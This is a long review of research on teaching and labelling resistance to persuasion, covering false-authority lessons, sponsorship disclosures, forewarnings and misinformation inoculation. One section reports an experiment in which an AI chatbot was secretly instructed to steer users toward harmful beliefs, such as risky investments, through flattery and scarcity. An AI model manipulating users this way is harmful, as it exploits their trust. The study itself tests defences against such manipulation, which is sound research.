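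Sagarin and colleagues conclude that people resist an advertisement only if they believe that it is manipulating its audience unfairly and that they are personally vulnerable to it. The two-question rule supports the first belief, called the inference of manipulative intent, because a reader who sees that the doctor is an actor can say what is unfair about the advertisement. The demonstration then shows readers that the advertisement has fooled them, which they are more likely to resent than an attempt to fool the public in general.

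This explanation fits the scores, but ratings of manipulation and persuasiveness can't establish which judgment comes first. A student may call an advertisement manipulative because they have already decided it is unconvincing. Research on product placement, in which companies pay for their products to appear in films and shows, gives the proposed order some support. Tessitore and Geuens compared a lesson that gave only facts about the practice with one that called it inappropriate. Both lessons led people to see more manipulative intent and lowered their intention to buy, so learners don't seem to need a teacher to tell them that a tactic is unfair.

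The demonstration may also make students distrust advertisements in general. Darke and Ritchie found that people deceived by one advertisement go on to distrust others, and Sagarin and colleagues deceived students in much the same way before teaching them. Some of the fall to 2.54 could therefore come from general suspicion, and the false-authority scores alone aren't enough to tell how much. Sagarin and Cialdini report, reassuringly, that students who went through the whole program clearly preferred messages from real authorities, but this preference is the difference between two scores, which can grow even when both scores fall.

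### Weak points in the measurements

The persuasiveness scores combined ratings that did not agree well with one another, which statisticians call low reliability. A student who found one false authority convincing was not especially likely to be convinced by the next, so an average over a few advertisements says little about how susceptible that student is in general. The usual correction is

observed effect = true effect × √reliability,

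with the effects measured in standard deviations. If reliability were 0.5, for example, a true effect of 0.40 would show up as 0.28, and a study would need twice as many students to detect it. This may be why Experiment 2 found no reliable fall for false authorities. Noisy scores also make it easier for a lucky sample to produce an impressive difference, however, so they are no reason to assume that the true effects are larger than the published ones. Some of the original effects on false authorities also met only a loose statistical standard, under which a useless lesson would appear to work up to one time in ten.

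All of the participants were college students, who regularly read and take tests and might absorb a ten-minute lesson better than most people. Students are also used to looking for the answer an instructor wants. The participants rated advertisements without spending any money. *Advertising*, a systematic review of research on deceptive advertising, criticizes the field for relying on self-reports and doing little work outside Western countries. The Hong Kong flattery experiments are a particular reason to worry about ratings, since people who saw through a compliment still favored the flatterer's coupon three days later.

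Students in Experiment 2 could apply the rule to advertisements they hadn't studied, which they couldn't have done if they had only memorized the faces in the lesson. But the new advertisements used the same tactic as the lesson. Going from a fake stockbroker to a fake dentist is a small step, and the result doesn't show how students would respond to a different tactic, such as a false deadline or a stranger who asks for a small favor.

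### The same method applied to scarcity

Coutinho and Sagarin (2007), in *Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement*, tested the approach on false claims that an offer is limited. Some first-year students in introductory psychology classes saw clear proof that scarcity advertisements had misled them. Others only read that some advertisements misuse scarcity, and another group read this and also rated how convincing they found a set of advertisements. The students then received two rules for telling legitimate from illegitimate scarcity and judged further advertisements. As in the authority experiment, those who had experienced being misled saw more manipulative intent and were harder to persuade.

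The result suggests that showing people their mistakes is a good way to teach them to recognize more than one tactic. It doesn't show that a lesson about one tactic protects people against the other, because the researchers tested each group of students on the tactic it had learned about.

Scarcity is also harder to teach by rule. A reader can often work out from the page that a doctor is an actor, but the claim "only 40 left" looks the same whether the seller has 40 or 40,000. The reader needs facts about the seller's stock or habits to apply a rule about legitimate scarcity, such as whether the seller has run the same "final" sale before. Students who can't get those facts may doubt every limited offer and turn down some honest ones.

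Other researchers have taught people to handle misleading claims without saying much about the persuader. In 1977 Harris trained consumers to separate what an advertisement states from what it implies, and they became less likely to believe the implied claims. Kardes and colleagues had people rank a product's features by importance, which made them more sensitive to what an advertisement left out. That exercise may carry over to new situations better than a list of tricks, because shoppers who know which facts matter can look for them however the seller tries to distract them.

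### Spotting the false expert and missing the small print

A later team of marketing researchers adapted the two-question lesson and tested whether learning about one tactic affects the response to another. They gave some of 90 undergraduates the lesson and the rest an unrelated task, then showed all of them an advertisement for a toolkit. Half saw an endorsement from Bob Vila, a well-known home improvement expert, and half saw one from Tim Allen, an actor who had starred in a television comedy about home improvement.

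The lesson taught students to reject the false expert without turning them against the real one. The researchers asked students how likely they would be to buy the toolkit if they cared only about buying from ethical companies. On a scale from 1 to 7, the lesson lowered the average for Allen's version from 3.83 to 2.52. For Vila's version, the average was 4.00 without the lesson and 4.10 with it. The question's mention of ethics may have made the difference larger than it would be in a store.

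Every version of the advertisement also contained a second trick. Large type at the top gave a half-off price of $34.99, but small type at the bottom limited the offer to members of the store's club. The chain had no stores in the area, so none of the students could be members, and they would have had to pay $69.99. Two multiple-choice questions tested whether they had understood this. Students who saw Allen averaged 1.38 correct answers out of two without the lesson and 0.81 with it, where random guessing would average 0.53. Students who saw Vila averaged 1.20 with or without the lesson.

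The lesson thus hurt students only when they had a false expert to catch. The researchers explain this with a theory of competing goals. In their account, a person's general goal of being vigilant includes narrower goals, such as watching for false experts and watching for restrictive footnotes. Pursuing one narrow goal suppresses the others, which usually helps people concentrate. Once students catch the false expert, they feel they have finished the job and don't read the footnote.

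If this is right, a lesson about the general goal should help with both tricks. The team tested this online with 297 American adults, average age 44, extending the research beyond students. One group took the lesson on endorsers. Another read that advertisers rely on people not looking closely, and that careful, critical reading is usually enough to catch them. This general lesson mentioned neither endorsers nor footnotes. A third group read an unrelated article. The test advertisement featured Nick Offerman, an actor whose character in a television comedy liked woodworking, and always included the restrictive footnote.

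| Lesson | How ethical the endorsement seemed (1 to 7) | Mentions of the footnote per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 24 |
| Endorsers only | 3.76 | 7 |
| Careful reading in general | 4.73 | 42 |

The specific lesson lowered the endorsement's rating almost three times as much as the general lesson did. However, people who took the specific lesson mentioned the footnote less than a third as often as people who had no lesson. The general lesson led people to mention the footnote more often.

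The second experiment measured the footnote effect less well than the first. People had two minutes to list up to five thoughts about the advertisement, and those who had just learned about false experts would naturally write about them. They might have read the footnote without mentioning it. The first experiment avoided this problem by asking everyone directly what they would pay, but it was small, and its overall pattern was not statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the two experiments with a third, similar one, the side effect was clear. The benefits of the general lesson were probably real too, but less certain.

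The online experiment contained no honest advertisement, so it doesn't show whether the general lesson, which may solve the problem of covering every tactic, helped people tell honest advertisements from misleading ones. Some of the people who took the lesson might have become equally critical of Bob Vila. The footnote result is more encouraging than the endorser result because people have to read a membership requirement to report it, whereas anyone can call an endorsement unethical. But the researchers would still have needed to show people a discount with no catch and see whether they believed it. In a post for the London School of Economics, one of the researchers favors teaching an open, impartial skepticism that aims to find out the truth over a defensive kind that rejects advertising as a whole. It isn't clear that a short text can produce the first kind without some of the second.

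The side effect also matters for agencies that publish separate advice on each scam, as the US Federal Trade Commission does with prize offers and home repairs. A homeowner who has just read about bogus contractors might look so hard for a fake license that he overlooks the payment terms. Nobody has shown that this happens outside the laboratory, and these experiments tested people only minutes after a lesson, while the tactic was fresh in their minds. After a week, people may well stop focusing so narrowly on that tactic, but they may also lose the protection the lesson gave them.

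### Tactics spread over several requests

In these lessons, readers could see the whole trick at once. The false expert and the footnote appeared on the same page, which readers could study for as long as they needed. In incremental commitment, by contrast, the small request comes first and the larger one later. In the low-ball, a close relative of the foot-in-the-door technique, the agent wins agreement to an attractive offer and then makes the terms worse, as when a car dealer agrees on a price and later says it didn't include the floor mats or the delivery fee. Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* describes the low-ball and foot-in-the-door as two-step procedures in which the first request changes how the target judges the second.

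*Compliance without Pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) reported the original experiments. In the first, people who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a larger one from the same person. In the second, the effect also appeared when two different people made the requests. Someone who closely watches one suspicious person may therefore still miss the tactic.

Neither request needs to contain anything false or unusual. If a neighbor asks a woman to sign a petition for a new playground, the petition looks the same whether or not the neighbor plans to ask her next week to run the fundraising. The tactic is the combination of the two requests, so she can't recognize it until the second one arrives, and then only if she remembers the first and connects them. Recognizing a false authority in an advertisement doesn't require remembering an earlier message.

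A person could protect herself by refusing every small favor, but most people who ask for one want only a signature or a cup of sugar. Waiting for the second request works better, but by then she has already agreed once, and people feel pressure to stay consistent with a position they have taken. To recognize the tactic, she also has to reinterpret her own earlier kindness as something that somebody arranged. The business student who accepted a beer from an older sister made this change of meaning only after the sister pointed out the consequences.

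There is little evidence on whether teaching or warning people helps them resist incremental commitment. Research on lessons has focused mostly on advertisements, and the closest experiments on sequences gave participants either no lesson or a warning that didn't describe the sequence.

Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, followed a small request with a larger one, without first teaching participants about the tactic. The larger request came from either the same person or a different one, either immediately or two days later. In three of the four combinations, people who had agreed to the small request were more likely to agree to the large one than people who heard only the large one. They were less likely to agree when the same person made the second request immediately.

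One explanation is that people spot the tactic when the same person makes both requests close together. That would fit the argument about memory, since a delay or a different requester hides the connection between the requests. But people may also refuse because they feel they have just done their share, or because a second request so soon seems rude. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask people what they thought was going on. Even if people do spot the tactic, an agent can keep them from noticing it by waiting two days or having a colleague make the second request.

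The most closely related experiments on warnings come from Dutch researchers who think a sequence of requests works partly by tiring the target. In *The path of least resistance*, Janssen, Fennis and colleagues propose that responding to the first request uses up self-control, and that people who are short of it rely on simple rules of thumb, which make them more likely to comply. If they are right, people taught to think hard about the final request would have to do so when their self-control is lowest.

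A warning might help people resist persuasion by letting them conserve self-control. Janssen, Fennis and Pruyn (2010), in *Forewarned is forearmed*, tested this on people whose self-control they had first depleted. Those who knew that an influence attempt was coming complied less with a later request in two experiments and produced more counterarguments in a third. They resisted as well as people who were not depleted. Because the warning concerned an influence attempt, the experiments don't show whether people can be taught to link a small request on Monday with a large one on Thursday.

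The theory behind these experiments, which treats self-control as a limited resource, is also in some doubt. Two of its leading proponents, Baumeister and Vohs (2016), concede that it needs updating, though they maintain that a revised version explains the evidence better than any alternative. The warning could have worked for another reason. Albarracín and Karan's review describes evidence that a warning irritates people and that the irritation prompts them to think of counterarguments. Counterarguments might help less against a foot-in-the-door request, which often makes no claim to refute, as when a coworker gets five minutes of help and then asks for an hour.

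A useful lesson might instead give people a question to ask at the second step, such as "Would I agree to this if it were the first thing they had asked me?" People can answer it without deciding whether the agent planned the sequence, and they can still agree to the request. But they have to notice the earlier step, which they might not do if a different person makes the larger request.

To test such a lesson properly, researchers would need to make the second request some days later, through someone the participants don't connect with the lesson, and count who actually helps. They would also need honest sequences of requests for comparison. A friend who asks for a second favor because the first went well isn't necessarily manipulating anyone, nor is a music teacher who offers a term of lessons after a free trial.

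## Disclosures and warnings delivered with the message

A person who has been taught about persuasion tactics still has to remember the lesson and spot the tactic when it appears. A label or warning delivered with the message identifies the tactic for them. The best-studied labels mark sponsored content, the advertising that companies pay to place inside films, articles, blogs and games. Even a careful reader may have no way of telling that a blogger got a free blender, so lessons in close reading would not help.

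### What sponsorship labels change

The meta-analysis by Eisend and colleagues, which found that disclosures lower people's opinions of a brand, covers 61 papers and 57 separate data sets. The studies compared people who saw a disclosure, such as a line in a blog admitting that the company supplied the product, with people who saw none. The table shows the average correlation between seeing a disclosure and each outcome. The last column converts each correlation r into a difference between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations, using the formula 2r/√(1 − r²), which assumes groups of equal size.

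| Outcome | Correlation with disclosure | Approximate difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | 0.255 | 0.53 |
| Understanding its persuasive intent | 0.257 | 0.53 |
| Resistance, such as skepticism or a feeling of deception | 0.110 | 0.22 |
| Credibility of the message or source | −0.132 | −0.27 |
| Attitude toward the brand | −0.108 | −0.22 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favor the brand | −0.023 | −0.05 |

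Every effect except the one on intentions was statistically significant. The effects shrink as the outcomes get closer to behavior. Labels clearly helped people see that they were looking at advertising, but opinions of the brand fell by less than half as much, and intentions hardly changed. The estimate for intentions comes from 66 results and about 137,600 people, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain why it is so small. In four of the data sets, people also recognized the brand more easily afterward, so a label can slightly help the advertiser.

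Eisend and colleagues then fitted a path model, a set of linked equations, to the pooled correlations. In the model, recognizing content as advertising improved memory of the brand but had almost no effect on opinions of it (−0.023). Understanding the persuasive intent lowered those opinions (−0.326) and had little effect on memory. This resembles the flattery experiments, in which thinking about persuaders' motives made people suspicious and thinking about tactics did not. The model is only suggestive, because some of its correlations average just three or four results and people who already dislike a brand may be quicker to notice its persuasive intent.

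### When the label appears and what it says

Timing made the largest difference, and nearly all of the harm to the advertiser came from disclosures shown after the sponsored content. Disclosure's correlation with brand attitude was −0.348 when it came after the content and −0.048 when it came at other times. Its correlation with credibility was −0.423 after the content and −0.014 at other times.

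Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh (2013), in *Can disclosures lead consumers to resist covert persuasion?*, offer an explanation based on how people correct their judgments. In their experiments, subtle product placements improved both recall of the brand and attitudes toward it. When the researchers told people to avoid being influenced, people corrected both. Disclosing the sponsorship alone had the same effect if the disclosure came after the placement. When it came first, people corrected only their recall and liked the brand as much as if they had seen no disclosure.

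To correct a judgment, people have to estimate how far the message has moved them and adjust their answer by that much. A viewer who reads the notice after the message can do this while her impression is fresh, whereas one who reads it beforehand may have stopped thinking about it by the time she forms an opinion. Correction could also affect the recall results, because the researchers recorded which brand people named, and a person can name a different brand without having forgotten anything.

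Because the adjustment rests on a guess, people can correct too much. Suppose a placement raises a viewer's rating of a soft drink from 4.0 to 4.5. If she believes it added a full point, she will answer 3.5, which is lower than if she had never seen the placement. Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh report correction rather than overcorrection, but most studies can't distinguish the two. The meta-analysis compares people who saw a disclosure with people who didn't, so a correlation of −0.348 could mean that people corrected by the right amount or by far too much. To find out, researchers need a third group that never saw the placement.

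A late label may appear after the viewer has switched off or bought the product, while an early one has to compete for attention. *A literature review of the effects of disclosing sponsored content* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2016) examined 21 studies and found that few people notice disclosures, though those who do draw on their persuasion knowledge. In the later meta-analysis, the correlation between disclosure and recognizing advertising was 0.396 in samples that included only people aware of the disclosure and 0.209 in the other samples.

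Plain wording also helped. Labels that used the word "advertising" were about twice as good at getting people to recognize ads (0.418 against 0.204), and labels that mentioned the intent to persuade were about twice as good at getting people to understand that intent (0.449 against 0.203). The effect on brand attitudes faded by 0.044 a year, which is fast for a correlation that averages −0.108, perhaps because people grew used to the labels. Eisend and colleagues ran about a hundred such comparisons, and around five would be significant by chance alone, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The timing results are much too strong for chance to be a likely explanation.

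### Warnings before an appeal

A forewarning tells people that someone is about to try to persuade them, or what position that person will argue for. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled experiments in which the coming appeal opposed participants' existing views. Some measured attitudes after the appeal, and others between the warning and the appeal. The table gives the effect of a warning in standard deviations. A positive number means that warned people moved toward the persuader's position.

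| | Attitudes before the appeal | Attitudes after the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Main sets of studies | +0.37 | −0.38 |
| Topic that affects the person soon | −0.31 | −0.92 |
| Topic that matters less | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Distracting task after the warning | +0.60 | +0.20 |

In the typical study, then, a warning first moved people toward the message and later helped them resist it. Wood and Quinn favor an explanation from the 1960s, that people who expect to give in agree early so as not to feel gullible later. The early shift was large when people were told that the speaker was an expert (0.71) and absent when the speaker was a peer (−0.04). It almost disappeared when the researchers said that they had canceled the appeal. A warning that gave only the topic had no reliable effect, which counts against the alternative explanation that people were moving toward the middle to seem open-minded.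 The expert speakers also tended to address factual questions and to have a reputation for being persuasive, so expertise may not explain all of the larger shift.

This could matter when a swindler claims false authority. A caller who says "I'm putting you through to our senior fraud investigator" has in effect forewarned the target of an appeal, and the target may start to agree before the investigator speaks. This early shift does no lasting harm if the target hears the appeal and then thinks it over, but a swindler can ask for a commitment before that.

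After the appeal, a warning protected people when the topic mattered to them and they had a chance to think. It did nothing on topics of little consequence, and a distracting task between the warning and the appeal removed the benefit. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, say that a warning works better with a delay before the message, because people use the time to prepare counterarguments. The benefit depends on their using the time this way. In three studies that filled part of a five- to ten-minute gap with a questionnaire, the warning had almost no effect (0.05). A program that telephones past fraud victims to warn them of further calls therefore relies on their thinking about the warning before the next call.

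Warned people resisted about as much when they knew only that someone wanted to persuade them (−0.45) as when they knew the topic and the position (−0.42). Wood and Quinn found no sign that the effect of a warning depended on whether the arguments in the appeal were strong or weak, but with only 17 studies, they could have missed a real difference. If there wasn't one, the warnings made people more suspicious in general without helping them tell strong arguments from weak ones.

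Warnings reduced persuasion but did not eliminate it. In seven studies that included a group who heard no appeal, people who got both the warning and the appeal still ended up about 0.21 closer to the persuader's position than that group, though this estimate is uncertain.

### Labels that name a practice or an author

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested whether a popup warning makes microtargeted political ads less persuasive. Microtargeting means showing people different messages according to what an advertiser knows about them. The researchers matched ads to participants' personalities. In three studies with 666, 432 and 669 people, participants found the matched ads more persuasive than the others, and a popup warning about the targeting made no meaningful difference.

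Labels that identify an AI author have done no better. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Labels credited the messages to either AI or a human expert. Most people believed the labels, but the messages moved participants' views by almost 10 percentage points on average whatever the label said.

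Whether the label failed depends on its purpose. An argument for paying student athletes is equally sound whoever wrote it, so readers who ignored the label may have been reasoning well. Crediting the message to a human expert made no difference either. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a false claim of expertise may not make a message more persuasive, at least when the message gives arguments.

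Fransen and colleagues distinguish between contesting a message's content, its source and its persuasive strategy. An AI-authorship label helps readers contest only the source. A microtargeting warning comes closer to identifying the strategy, but a reader who learns that an ad suits her personality still doesn't know which words are influencing her, or how she would have felt about a version written for someone else. She can't correct for the ad's influence because she has to guess its size and direction. A label that marked a specific phrase as a false deadline would give her something to check.

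Naming the tactic could plausibly help, but these studies don't establish that it does. The warnings in the forewarning experiments worked without naming any tactics. The popup may have failed because most people care little about a stray political ad, and Wood and Quinn found that warnings had no effect on topics of that kind. People can also rate an ad as persuasive without being persuaded by it. A proper test would show the same ad with different labels.

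### Naming tactics during a chatbot conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that names persuasion tactics. In their experiment, 488 American participants first rated how true eight statements were, from 0 to 100. The system then offered each person a few topics on which their belief and confidence were low, and they chose the one they would be most likely to ask a chatbot about. Participants then exchanged seven to ten messages with an AI agent secretly instructed to steer them toward something harmful, such as risky investments for a person who wanted help managing money.

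All participants talked to the same AI agent, but 238 also saw the disclosures. After the agent's third reply, a notice interrupted the conversation with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure in it as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic (flattery or scarcity, for example), explained how it might be affecting the reader, and identified the agent's possible hidden aim. A summary styled like a nutrition label kept a running count across the conversation.

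People without the disclosures moved an average of 15.3 points toward the belief that the AI agent was promoting, and people with them moved 3.3 points. The difference of 12 points is half a standard deviation, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The researchers describe it as a 78 percent reduction. That percentage is less certain than the 12-point difference because people discussed statements they had rated low, and low ratings tend to rise somewhat when people rate the same statements again, even without a discussion in between.

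The disclosures also changed how people saw the AI agent. On a seven-point scale, trust in its good intentions was 5.02 without the disclosures and 3.51 with them. People's intention to follow at least some of its advice fell less, from 4.24 to 3.23. This fits a familiar pattern in which people think badly of a persuader but don't necessarily refuse to go along.

People confronted the AI agent about its motives in only 4.6 percent of their messages. They disputed what it had said in 28.4 percent and showed no resistance in 40.5 percent. These figures include the opening messages, which people sent before they saw any notice, so they probably understate how much people resisted afterward. People who resisted less tended to move further toward the agent's position. Resisting may have protected people from persuasion, or those who were unconvinced to begin with may have resisted more.

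The experiment had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether the disclosures helped people tell honest chatbots from dishonest ones. The disclosures may have made people more suspicious of AI assistants in general. By the end, after both groups had learned the truth about the AI agent, belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind had fallen by 0.43 points among people who had seen the disclosures and by 0.06 among the others. But three other measures of general trust fell by similar amounts in both groups.

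The labels were also unrealistically accurate. The AI agent had to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface took the label directly from that choice. A company that wanted to protect people from someone else's chatbot would have to infer the tactic from the text alone. Smith and colleagues tested this by having a language model judge 100 replies. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two of the researchers agreed with each other only moderately (0.35 to 0.49), and the model hardly agreed with them at all (0.01 to 0.11). Since even trained people had trouble agreeing on which replies contained which tactic, the categories may be as much of a problem as the model.

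The study also doesn't settle whether naming tactics is what helps. The same people got a general warning and an explanation of the AI agent's possible aims, and the sponsorship research suggests that knowing a persuader's intent may account for most of the benefit. Nobody checked the beliefs again later, and the protection might fade, as it seemed to with the flattering leaflet in Hong Kong.

### What labels and lessons can each do

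A label can supply facts that no skill would uncover, such as a payment to a blogger or the instructions given to a chatbot. It can also help people remember what was said earlier. The running summary in the DISARM interface, for example, connects one reply with earlier ones, which a target of incremental commitment would otherwise have to do alone. Labels also spare people the effort of searching for tactics while they are trying to follow a conversation.

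But a label requires someone who knows about the tactic and is willing to reveal it. The law can make a drinks company disclose that it paid for a scene in a film, though it can't get a swindler to put a warning on his own phone call. If honest advertisers label their messages and dishonest ones don't, people might come to treat a missing label as a sign of safety. None of these experiments examined that possibility.

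People can use a lesson anywhere, including at the front door and on the telephone. It can also cover what to do next, such as calling the bank back. Its weakness is that the learner has to remember it in time. It is still unknown whether labels eventually teach people to manage without them. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by removing the labels after a few conversations, giving people a mixture of honest and manipulative chatbots, and comparing these people with others who had taken a ten-minute lesson instead.

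Disclosures may also depend on what people already know about advertising. In the sponsorship meta-analysis, disclosures helped adults recognize advertising (0.300) but had almost no effect on recognition among children and adolescents (0.019), who are still learning what advertisers want.

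## Lessons in the techniques of misinformation

Most misleading posts on social media carry no label, so psychologists have tried teaching people the techniques these posts use. Their experiments are far larger than those on false experts in advertisements, and have led to a long dispute over whether learners become better judges or only more suspicious.

### From one belief to many topics

In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory, which compares persuasion to infection. A vaccine contains a weakened virus that prompts the body to make antibodies. McGuire proposed that a weakened argument against a belief could likewise prepare people to defend that belief. For example, a mother who favors vaccination might read a weak argument against it, along with the reasons the argument fails.

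A lesson that rebuts one false claim protects one belief, so a campaign would need a new lesson for every rumor, written before the rumor spreads. Technique-based inoculation uses weakened examples to teach people a manipulation technique, so that they resist later uses of it on any topic. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, argue that this is more practical because facts are often hard to establish, especially in politics, while the same techniques recur across false stories.

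A typical lesson warns people that someone may try to manipulate them, names a technique, explains what is wrong with it, and gives a harmless example. The examples in Roozenbeek and colleagues' videos are funny and nonpolitical, so that viewers don't feel that the lesson is attacking their side. The video on incoherent arguments uses a joke from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

In the best-known inoculation games, players take the role of the manipulator. In Bad News, which takes about 15 minutes, the player is a fake-news publisher who has to win followers without losing all credibility. The player earns badges for six techniques, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and emotional language. Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19, teaches three techniques, including the use of fake experts, a form of false authority.

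### Ninety-second videos

Roozenbeek and colleagues made five videos, each about one technique, and tested them on 5,416 Americans. Each person watched either one of the videos or a neutral one, then rated ten invented social media posts. Every post had a manipulative and a neutral version, similar in content and length, and each person saw one of the two at random. The table shows how much each video widened the gap between the ratings of manipulative and neutral posts, in standard deviations. Effects with an asterisk could be due to chance.

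| Technique | Recognizing the technique | Judging which posts to trust | Choosing which posts to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Attacks on a person instead of an argument | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The average effect falls from 0.50 for recognition to 0.21 for trust and 0.17 for sharing. The effects of sponsorship labels also got smaller as the outcomes measured got closer to behavior. A year later, the researchers repeated the test of the emotional-language video with 1,068 people and found larger effects, of 0.67 for recognition, 0.44 for trust and 0.34 for sharing. They also varied the order of the questions, in case asking about manipulation first made people reluctant to share, but the order made no difference.

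None of these outcomes measures persuasion. Recognition shows whether people know the tactic, and confidence, the researchers' fourth outcome, shows how people rate their own skill. Trust comes closest, but nobody checked whether a post changed what readers believed about its subject. Willingness to share is only an intention, and people sometimes share things they doubt. The manipulative posts were also not always false. Because a true report of a factory fire can use frightening language and a false one can be dull, a reader could become excellent at spotting the language without getting better at spotting falsehoods.

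The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one of them. Within a day, some viewers saw a headline and chose from four answers the technique it contained. One headline presented better schools and less street crime as the only two choices. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen a video. Viewers did better, with an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.09, or at most 4.5 percentage points. This was just below the 0.10 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

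An effect that small could still justify a cheap advertisement that reaches millions. But every headline contained a technique, so the trial could not detect people who had begun to see manipulation everywhere. Some viewers may also have picked "false dichotomy" just because they had heard the term the day before.

### Better judges or more suspicious ones

In the early studies of the games, players rated true and fake news before and after playing. They trusted fake news less afterward, and the researchers took this as evidence that the games worked. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed the data from five of these papers to test whether players had merely become warier of all news.

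They measured discrimination with the area under the curve, or AUC, which uses every point on the rating scale and needs fewer assumptions than d'. It is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item as more reliable than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. They measured suspicion separately, with the formula

B″<sub>D</sub> = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF],

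where H is the share of true items a person believes and F is the share of fake items. The result runs from −1 for someone who believes everything to 1 for someone who believes nothing. Suppose a reader believes 80 percent of true stories and 40 percent of fake ones, and after a lesson believes 60 percent and 20 percent. Like lesson A in the first section, this lesson has made her more suspicious but no better a judge. Her suspicion score has gone from −0.45 to 0.45, while her d' is still 1.10.

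The table shows some of the results from the reanalysis.

| Group | AUC before | AUC after | Suspicion before | Suspicion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Bad News study, 13,564 players | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| 2020 experiment, 96 Bad News players | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 2020 experiment, 102 Tetris players | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 2021 experiment, 151 Go Viral! players | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
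| 2021 experiment, 235 people in the control group | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Players became clearly more suspicious. They also became slightly better at telling true from false, but so did people who had not played the games. The first study looks like an exception, though it had no control group and its true and fake headlines were poorly matched. The researchers had invented the fake headlines, while the true ones had been widely reported. A player who had become suspicious of everything unfamiliar would still have believed the true headlines, and so would have appeared better at telling the two apart.

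These data can't rule out a small real benefit. The 2020 experiment, for instance, had only three true items, which is very few for measuring how well people tell true items from fake ones. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, therefore used eight true tweets and 24 false ones. Four teams of students at the University of Victoria each ran a version of the experiment, with 353 participants in all. Among those who played Bad News, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51, and players did not get better at telling the two apart.

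One study in India, with 1,002 participants, found a substantial improvement of 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterward, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. The improvement disappeared (0.04), and this time the game did not make people more suspicious either.

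### The reply from the inoculation researchers

Some inoculation researchers changed the lesson in response to the criticism. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that the games might affect how people judge real news, and added exercises with feedback. According to figures that Seabrooke and colleagues collected, in one of the paper's experiments Bad News alone shifted people's general tendency to believe or doubt by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 when feedback followed the game. The gain in discrimination with feedback was tiny, at 0.06.

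The main reply is a much larger reanalysis by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and, like their critics, separated discrimination from suspicion. They conclude that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination without making people more skeptical overall.

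Tom Stafford, a psychologist outside the dispute, was partly persuaded. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, he praises the report's open data and preregistration but points out that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If their fake items share some flaw, such as being unrealistically easy to spot, pooling more of the experiments doesn't remove it. An earlier pooled analysis, which the American Psychological Association cited in a consensus statement, can't settle the matter, because Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) have serious doubts about its methods, set out in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*.

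Most of these results are consistent with a small improvement in discrimination, which a study of 37,025 people can detect but studies of 150 or 353 cannot. The evidence is stronger for the videos than for Bad News, because the video experiments paired each manipulative post with a closely matched neutral version. But even the favorable results mostly concern posts that researchers wrote to display a technique. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* explains that the main criterion for choosing the misinformation posts was whether they used a technique, not whether they were false. A learner who passes such a test has learned to spot the technique but may still be unable to tell true news from fake.

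### New examples, new settings and untaught techniques

Learners can apply these lessons to new examples of a technique. In the 2020 Bad News experiment, described in *Good News about Bad News*, players trusted misleading test headlines less even though these differed from the headlines in the game. However, this may be partly due to general suspicion, which would apply to any headline.

It is harder to show that people use a lesson when nobody asks them to. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed people either Roozenbeek and colleagues' emotional-language video or a control video partway through a simulated feed. Across four experiments with 3,832 participants, the researchers recorded what people liked and shared and how long they looked at each post.

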